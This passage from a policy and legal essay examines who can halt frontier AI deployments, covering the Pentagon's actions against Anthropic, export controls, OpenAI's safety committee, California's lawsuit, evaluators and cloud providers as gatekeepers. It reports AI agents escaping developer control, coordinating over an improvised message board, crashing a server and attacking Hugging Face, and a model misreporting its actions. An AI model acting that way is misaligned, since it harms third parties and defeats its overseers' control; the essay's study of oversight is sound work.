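Many smaller partners started to pull away. Defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began reviewing their dependence on it, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

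Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not cut Anthropic off. According to press reports from early March, all three said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unconnected with the Department of War. Four technology trade associations, whose members include the big cloud companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

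The companies then made larger deals with Anthropic. On 6 April, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new computing capacity. On 20 April, while one of the two designations was still in force, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next ten years.

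This roughly fits the condition. A contractor that uses Claude to write reports can switch to another model fairly cheaply, while losing the Pentagon as a customer might ruin it. The cloud companies had the opposite incentives. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main joint cloud contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion, while Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft alone. Amazon also had a large stake to protect, as its Anthropic preferred stock rose in value by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

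The comparison is crude, because the three companies do much more government work than one contract covers, and an angry administration could have hurt them in other ways. The cloud companies' lawyers may also have concluded that Hegseth had no power to order a general boycott. If so, the companies would have expected a small penalty, and the case is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a lawful threat.

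They also didn't have to hold out for long. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the measures before her on 26 March, in an order that took effect a week later. Hegseth's boycott was therefore in force for just under five weeks, only slightly longer than the 30 days' notice AWS gives when it ends a standard contract without cause.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth relied on two laws. Lin heard the challenge to the president's order, the boycott and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

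| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Who can create a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
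| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The government conceded to Lin that no statute authorised the boycott. It argued that she should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the department could enforce the boycott informally by denying new contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

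She also rejected the formal designation under § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on particular contract terms does not fit that description. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his officials had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

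Although Lin ruled for Anthropic on other claims, she ruled against it on the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the department free to choose another supplier, as she had already made clear in her March order (Lin, 2026).

One of the precedents she cited matters to any supplier under this sort of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to end their business with a gun-rights group, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. Under that rule, an official who pressed a cloud provider to end a contract could have broken the law even if the provider had a valid right to end it.

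The D.C. Circuit interpreted a broader statute, section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's own training as manipulation because it had taught Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic's motive did not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the majority thought that control over training and possible updates was enough.

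Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that under the ruling, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She believed Congress had been concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, rather than an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

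The two courts interpreted different statutory language, so both could be right about the statutes. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts were explaining the same official's decision in the same week.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that developers will be less willing to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the designation under § 4713 remains in force, and contractors have to keep Claude out of the work it covers.

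The government objected to limits on Claude's use. The Pentagon's pressure had little to do with whether Claude was too dangerous to sell, and the government kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a more capable model. A cloud provider that obeyed Hegseth would have interrupted Claude's deployment because Anthropic had refused to remove two safety restrictions.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

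In June 2026 the government stopped two of Anthropic's models without using anyone's contract. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a government directive, quoted by AllMind, to "suspend all access" to both models "by any foreign national". Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the restrictions.

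Anthropic publicly disputed the basis for the directive but turned both models off for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A French engineer working in Chicago would have counted as a foreign national, and so would many employees of Anthropic's business customers.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic made both models available again, but Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations.

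No supplier had to decide whether it would gain or lose by acting. Anthropic did not have the 90 days to look for other machines that it would have if SpaceX gave notice under their agreements. Deliberately breaking American export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would treat compliance as a question of profit.

The directive's export controls also applied to access by any route, so moving the model from Amazon's computers to Google's would not have made it lawful for a foreign national to use it.

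## Stopping powers written for the public: attorneys general, evaluators and auditors

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control law, so it did not need Anthropic's agreement. No published agreement gives an outside body comparable power to stop a frontier model to protect the public. The closest arrangement is at OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit parent may halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI promise to preserve that power. Outside evaluators, auditors and government testers examine models or expect to, but they are not known to have any right to do more than advise.

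### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI could not restructure in October 2025 without risk if Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California objected. Both supervise charities in their states, and each reviewed the plan for more than a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorneys general asked for safety terms, whereas Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, obtained shares and cloud sales.

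The main term of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models". The committee needs no triggering event and does not have to give OpenAI notice or time to fix the problem. It may halt even a model that passes all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

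OpenAI also agreed that directors deciding a safety question must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A cloud provider deciding whether to suspend a developer has no such duty.

But the committee is not really an outside body. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the nonprofit's board, though he attends the company's board meetings as an observer. In September 2026 every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

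This overlap weakens the committee's last resort, which is for the nonprofit to replace the company's directors if the company ignores an order to halt a release. Most of the people voting would be voting on their own removal. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

The committee has nevertheless delayed models. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter partly answered this criticism in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

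These are the clearest known cases of anyone using a written power to hold back a frontier model. The public account of his testimony does not identify the models, the committee's reasons for wanting a delay or how long the delays lasted. The committee received its authority in September 2024, so both requests may have come before OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general.

### What the attorneys general can do themselves

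The agreement doesn't let Bonta order OpenAI to halt a release. He has a right to meet senior managers every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, and to receive timely information about OpenAI's operations. OpenAI must tell him in advance if it materially changes the safety committee's authority. It must also give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. He may hire experts to review such a step at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware's terms are similar.

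The agreement does not require OpenAI to give notice before releasing a new model, however dangerous. The 21 days' notice does not apply to releases, though Bonta might hear about one at a quarterly meeting.

If OpenAI took away the committee's power, Bonta could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which has jurisdiction over disputes under the agreement. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. He would have a much harder case if the committee approved a model he considered dangerous, because the agreement allows the committee to halt a release but does not require it to. He would probably have to prove that the directors had considered profits or neglected their duties, and most of the evidence would be inside OpenAI.

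Bonta may also be able to take the more drastic step of challenging the restructuring itself. He agreed not to object to it on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so if he found that it had misled him, he could argue that he was no longer bound by that agreement. A judge would be reluctant to undo a deal on which investors had since staked tens of billions of dollars, so OpenAI might not take the threat very seriously.

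### The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

There is no public evidence that the committee or the attorneys general caused any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026. OpenAI slowed its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack and its own finding that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In September it paused training again, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI presented both as its own decisions. It said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but it is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

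OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after rating it at the critical level for cyber capabilities. The committee could have stopped that release, but OpenAI has not published an account of its review.

OpenAI also described shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as its own decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. She also said it needed to tell users more accurately what it had done. The article mentions neither the committee nor the attorneys general.

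That is weak evidence that they played no part. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can delay a model just by asking questions, and OpenAI might not mention those questions in a press statement. Bonta's investigation was already public when OpenAI shelved the model, which gave the company another reason to be careful. But the failed tests are enough to explain the decision.

### California's lawsuit

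Bonta told reporters that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico story cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent, whose committee he had helped protect a year earlier.

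The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. The department also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

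Bonta makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. Neither is a claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. He could have brought both even if he had never negotiated with OpenAI, and he could bring similar claims against Anthropic, which has no such agreement.

He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties could be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, together they would owe $400,000. The state may argue that each customer OpenAI misled was a separate violation,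 which would make the total much larger.

The suit also suggests that the agreement gave Bonta less information than he needed. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If the state is right, regular meetings probably did not give Bonta the information his subpoenas failed to obtain.

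Bonta sued 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, but press accounts of the suit do not mention a request for one. A final ruling could take years.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers host embedded evaluators from independent organisations, who would work inside the company and examine its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

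An embedded evaluator might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain reports that an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were using an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack began on 11 July, so an outside evaluator who saw the same reports would have had two weeks to object.

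But she could not have insisted. Neither company is known to have given its evaluators a right to delay a model or halt a test. Their influence will depend largely on whom they may tell when managers reject their advice. An evaluator who could take her concerns to OpenAI's safety committee would reach people with the power to act. If her contract required her to keep those concerns confidential, she could do little except resign.

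OpenAI could probably also drop its evaluators without breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for not following it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing, but the separate document it published in May 2026 to comply with the law states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties. Bonta might still argue, as he does in the current suit, that a company misleads the public when it breaks a safety promise.

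### The White House accord's auditors

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" under which the companies will maintain "robust internal controls". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee.

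A company's financial auditor can't close the business either. An auditor's refusal to approve the accounts matters because securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and lenders usually ask for them too. The accord is not known to attach any consequence to a bad audit. A bank or cloud provider could attach one by making a clean audit a condition of its own contract with a developer, but none is known to have done so.

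An audit of internal controls may also miss the danger. If a developer's rules allow it to release a model that can help a novice make a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its rules. To catch the danger, she would need authority to judge the rules or test the model.

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. That official could put informal pressure on a developer, as Hegseth did to Anthropic, but Trump has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and is unlikely to want a release stopped.

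### Government testers

The US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with developers. The two institutes examined an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and published their results four weeks later.

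According to an article on RedState, a conservative opinion site, the Trump administration has since set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release (*OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, 2026). A developer could decline to submit a model if it expected bad findings, or release a reviewed model despite findings it disliked.

Government testers have colleagues with legal powers. The American institute belongs to the department that imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so a worrying test result could in principle lead to a similar order within days. It is unclear whether the institute's work contributed to the June order. Britain's institute has no power to block a release, and British officials have less legal power than American officials over a company based in San Francisco.

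### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who may say stop | On what finding | How fast | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee | Any safety or security concern; no fixed threshold | Immediately, if it knows about the problem | The nonprofit's board; the attorneys general through the courts |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | A judge, at their request | A broken promise or a breach of general law | Days for an emergency order; months or years for a final ruling | The courts |
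| Embedded evaluators | Only the developer | None announced | No set time | Nobody known |
| White House accord's auditors | Only the developer | None announced | No set time | Nobody; the accord is voluntary |
| US and UK testing agreements | Only the developer | None known | No set time | Nobody, unless officials use a separate law |

### Advice or a veto

A developer is more likely to give access to outsiders who cannot stop its deployments. It can let them in without negotiating over what counts as dangerous, and its engineers can mention a worrying result without fearing that this will delay the launch. Once an evaluator has a veto, anything the staff tell her could delay the product, so the company's lawyers will want to check it first. OpenAI's redacted replies to Bonta are an extreme example of what people disclose to someone who may take them to court.

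Advisers can also help those who do have power. METR could not give OpenAI orders, but it investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported that about 700 agents had taken part. California now alleges the same number in its lawsuit.

Another reason to limit evaluators to advice is that their expertise may be too narrow for release decisions. Someone who can measure whether a model helps with making a virus may be no better than others at weighing that risk against the medical research the model would speed up. Few organisations can run such tests, and some might refuse the work if they could be sued over every release they blocked or allowed.

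Tests also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator who vetoed every flagged model would block 28 models, 19 of them safe. That might be justified if one of the nine dangerous models could cause a catastrophe, but developers would soon object that most of the blocked models were safe.

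The argument for a veto is that a company can ignore advice when it has the most to gain by doing so. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft against testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India, and Microsoft went ahead. Kolter's committee met no resistance when it asked for delays, but OpenAI knew that the committee could insist on them. OpenAI might have resisted the same requests from a committee without that power.

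Some politicians want a legally binding stopping power. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reports that Bonta supports the idea of a kill switch and that Representative Ted Lieu has introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered research into a kill switch for rogue agents. Such a switch would shut down a system already causing trouble, which is a different task from deciding whether to release one.

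The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows the risk of giving a single official a veto over releases. Hegseth used his powers against the company after it refused to remove safety restrictions. An official with a veto could demand the same concession in return for approval, so a developer would need a quick way to challenge the decision before a judge.

A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. An evaluator could, for example, stop a model for two weeks while the developer ran more tests. A body such as OpenAI's safety committee would then decide, so the evaluator would not have to make the final judgement. The 19 safe models would reach the public two weeks late. The hold would also have to cover internal testing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models OpenAI had not released.

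## Does private power to stop deployment protect the public?

An outside evaluator may discover that a model is dangerous without having any right to stop it. A cloud provider can switch off the machines that run the model, but may never hear what the evaluator found. Anyone who expects private contracts to protect the public has to show that some counterparty has both the power and the knowledge, and will use them well. The argument has five premises:

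1. Counterparties can stop a deployment.
2. They can learn that the deployment is dangerous.
3. They have reason to act on what they learn.
4. Their action reduces the danger instead of moving it elsewhere.
5. They may legitimately make the decision.

All five conditions have to hold in the same case. If power, knowledge, motive and effect were each present in 70% of dangerous releases, independently of one another, all four would be present in only about 24%. This figure excludes legitimacy, which is a separate question about who ought to decide.

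### Switching off the machines

A cloud provider can take a large service offline. AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler was down for about a month until it found another host. A frontier developer with several suppliers is harder to stop, though losing one large supplier could still shrink its service considerably.

A provider's control is fairly crude, though. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed making cloud companies part of AI regulation, rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. It found that providers could not yet cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a developer ran a dangerous model and a safe one in the same account, the provider might have to stop both or neither.

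### Finding out what a model can do

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect model weights from theft. As record keepers, they would know who their largest customers are and how much computing each uses. As verifiers, they would check what customers report, such as whether a large training run took place. As enforcers, they would restrict computing for customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and may refuse to let them board, and banks report suspicious transfers.

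Providers already collect much of the information that record keeping requires. They know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and many can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. They could probably use this data to distinguish a large training run from a service answering users, and to estimate how many calculations the run involved.

A provider can learn little from that information about how dangerous a model is. A model that can explain how to make a virus may use chips in the same way as one that refuses. A provider would currently need to see a developer's code or data to find out what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a safety test. Heim and colleagues call that level of access "not acceptable", because providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they have to maintain their machines or obey the law.

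A provider may also prefer not to know what a developer is deploying, because checking could increase its own liability. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes two early American cases about online defamation. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable, wrongly believing that it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen its message boards, which exposed it to greater liability for what users wrote. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) describes the same problem inside companies. An employer may avoid investigating its staff if what it finds can be used against it in court.

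A supplier could instead rely on someone who has examined the model. The developer might pass on an outside laboratory's results, or it might use confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. This would let the developer prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a particular test and got a particular result. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

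### Constitutional limits on monitoring

American law may also limit how far the government can use cloud companies to watch their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines two constitutional objections to this.

The first comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally apply when AWS searches a customer's files for its own purposes, but it can apply if AWS searches mainly to help the authorities. Courts have drawn this line in cases about child sexual abuse images. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files, because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to search for them. A law that told cloud providers to search customers' training data for signs of a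 dangerous model would be harder to defend, because it would require the search itself.

Lu thinks the Constitution probably does not protect records of how much computing a customer bought, because the provider keeps them for ordinary business reasons. But encrypting training data shows that the customer expects privacy, and Lu argues that courts should treat that expectation as reasonable, though they have not settled the question. The provider's terms of service would not necessarily remove the protection, since courts disagree about whether accepting such terms amounts to consenting to a search.

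The First Amendment raises a different problem, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. A requirement to report the date and size of a training run would probably survive because these are plain facts, but a court would examine more strictly a requirement to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, since that is an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and the court never fully resolved the question.

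Lu concludes that regulators face a trade-off between information that is easy to collect and information that reveals the risk. Using an outside laboratory would avoid much of this difficulty. If the developer agrees to the test, the cloud provider doesn't have to search anything or give an opinion about the model.

### A reason to act

A supplier that depends on a developer's payments may be reluctant to act against it. The lawyers, accountants and investment banks whose cooperation companies need for large transactions may be reluctant to act against their clients for the same reason. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this dependence among the known weaknesses of using such firms to control their clients. These firms may also care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and when several work on one transaction, each may leave some of the oversight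 to the others.

Reputation might give suppliers a stronger motive. If a model hosted by Microsoft helped someone cause a disaster, Microsoft could lose customers and face years of investigations. But that motive is strongest after a danger becomes public, and a supplier that expects the developer to take most of the blame may do little beforehand.

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should supply the missing motive by imposing liability on people who did not commit the misconduct but could have prevented it. The table applies his four conditions for such liability, as Zittrain quotes them, to a cloud provider.

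| Condition | A cloud provider hosting a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct | Probably met for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owns |
| Private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate | Usually met |
| The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers | Doubtful if the developer can move to another supplier |
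| Legal rules can make the gatekeeper detect it at reasonable cost | Plausible for the size of a training run, doubtful for a dangerous ability |

The second condition conflicts with part of the favorable argument. Trusting suppliers to use their contractual rights means believing they already have good incentives, but Kraakman's case for a legal duty is strongest when they don't. His framework also assumes misconduct, whereas a developer may release a very dangerous model without breaking any law. And he counted harm to innocent third parties, which here would include every business that lost a service it depended on.

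Lawrence Cunningham argues that the threat of liability can discourage firms from acting as gatekeepers at all, and that rewards may work better. A regulator could, for example, compensate a cloud provider for the rental income it loses while a dangerous model is offline. This would remove much of the cost of stopping a deployment, but it would also give a provider with idle machines a reason to report poorly supported concerns.

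### The laws behind the cloud proposal

Heim and colleagues did not expect providers to carry out all four roles voluntarily. They thought the American government would need new legal authority to require a provider to halt a training run or a deployment. They started from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report when one trained a very large model. The order let the government make a provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but not an American developer with a dangerous model.

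President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to carry out the order's cloud provisions, and Lu still called the rule a draft in late 2025. The proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not remove its whole legal basis. California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed testing and other duties on models above a computing threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but not on the companies that rent them machines.

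Providers could still add safety rules to their terms of service, as Heim and colleagues suggest. That would give them a clearer right to suspend a dangerous model, but no new reason to exercise that right.

### Where the danger goes

If a developer can move a suspended model to another company's machines, the first supplier may only delay its deployment. The new host might also have weaker security, which would make the weights easier to steal.

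For training, Heim and colleagues give a fairly strong reply. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last one. If the legal threshold is just above the amount used to train current models, a developer would have to divide its next training run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies have that much capacity, and connecting their machines would slow the training.

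Their reply does not work as well for a deployment. Each copy of a finished model can answer users on its own, so a developer can spread the copies across many suppliers without connecting them. It may also move them to a country with looser rules. Zittrain describes a similar development in file sharing. The Supreme Court ruled against the software company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because the newest versions no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down. Published model weights would also work without such a service.

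Customers who would misuse a suspended model can also switch to a rival developer's model. If 80% of them found an equally capable substitute, the suspension would prevent only 20% of the harm.

A delay may still be valuable. If a model is good at breaking into computers, two extra weeks could let software companies fix the weaknesses it found. The benefit would be much greater if every large supplier acted on the same finding, because the developer could not easily switch to another one.

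### Who should decide

A company is normally free to stop helping with something it considers dangerous, and the developer accepted the supplier's rights when it signed the contract. Few people would think AWS has to keep running a model that AWS sincerely believes could kill thousands.

However, the people affected by the decision did not sign the contract that allows it. A supplier need not publish its reasons or hear from the hospital or school that will lose the service. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo describes how American regulators already make large companies inspect and discipline the firms they do business with. He warns that a badly designed system of this kind would create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

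Private control would also treat developers unequally. Anthropic needs Google's machines, but Google runs Gemini on its own machines, so no outside cloud company can suspend Gemini. Relying on suppliers to stop deployments would give developers another reason to build their own data centers. Heim and colleagues recognise that a provider and a developer have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports when they belong to one company or a close partnership. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and, if necessary, direct inspections by a regulator.

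A supporter of private power can reply that suppliers will have the power to stop deployments anyway. AWS makes a choice whether it suspends a dangerous model or leaves it running. This is a good argument for setting rules on how suppliers use that power, but a weaker argument for trusting their judgement.

### The Equator Principles

Banks have put public-interest conditions in private contracts for more than two decades. In June 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary environmental and social rules for project finance (lending for a single project such as a dam or pipeline). The rules draw on standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies.

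A bank first sorts a project by how much damage it could do. For the riskiest projects, an independent consultant reviews the plans, and the borrower promises in the loan contract to follow an agreed programme for reducing the harm. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank works with it to fix the problem and, if that fails, may use its remedies as a lender. This process resembles an ordinary covenant and cure period, except that the covenant protects people outside the contract.

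Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam (2007), in *Banking on the Equator*, compared banks that had adopted the principles with banks that had not. The adopters were larger and had better social and environmental policies. Scholtens and Dam also found no significant share price reaction around the announcements. This suggests that a bank can accept such conditions without alarming its investors.

These results do not show that the Equator Principles made banks more careful, because banks with good policies may have been more likely to join. The comparison also covered banks rather than projects, so it does not show whether fewer people lost their homes or whether rivers were cleaner. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without Equator lenders, including projects that those lenders refused and someone else financed.

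The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows why those refused or abandoned projects matter. Several Equator banks helped finance it despite opposition from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared for its water supply. After large protests, the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan in March 2017, and the buyer took its place as a lender. The pipeline still opened a few months later.

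The scheme is also easy to leave. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo all withdrew in early 2024.

Lenders have the most influence before they pay out a loan, when a borrower that fails a review cannot start building. A cloud provider could similarly require a test before it delivers the machines for a new model, when refusing would not yet interrupt anyone's service.

### A redrafted clause

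A hypothetical clause can show what better drafting might achieve. It would replace all the supplier's other safety grounds for suspending a developer, except emergencies such as an attack in progress. It would work best if every large supplier's contract included it.

1. Before a new model above an agreed size goes on sale, a laboratory named in the contract tests it for a list of dangers. Neither company can dismiss the laboratory alone.
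2. If the model crosses an agreed limit, the laboratory informs the developer, a named regulator and every supplier. The suppliers stop adding capacity for that model.
3. A second laboratory repeats the test within 14 days. If it agrees, the suppliers must stop serving the model to customers. The developer keeps its weights, its other models and enough machines to work on a repair.
4. The developer can appeal to an independent arbitrator, who must rule within seven days. The suspension ends when a laboratory clears a repaired version, or after 60 days unless the arbitrator extends it.
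5. A supplier that follows the findings in good faith owes the developer no damages. It loses this protection if it knew that a finding was false.

The two stages would reduce the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example of 200 new models, one test flagged nine of the ten dangerous models and 19 safe ones. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent, about eight dangerous models and two safe ones would fail both. The suppliers would suspend about ten models instead of 28, but would miss two dangerous ones instead of one. Laboratories that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

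The word "must" in the third step matters more than the protection from damages. In the hypothetical example, suspending the model would cost the cloud provider $1 billion, but the provider would itself suffer only $200 million of the expected harm. Suppose $400 million of that cost came from lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the clause removed all of it. Suspending the model would still cost the provider $600 million, so it would probably do nothing if the clause merely allowed it to act.

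Someone also has to enforce the duty. The developer won't sue its supplier for failing to suspend it, and the two companies could quietly agree to delete the clause. The contract could therefore give an outside body, such as a state attorney general, the right to enforce the duty and to block changes to the clause. American law lets outsiders enforce a contract if the parties meant them to have that right.

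The table compares the clause with the standard terms that cloud providers publish.

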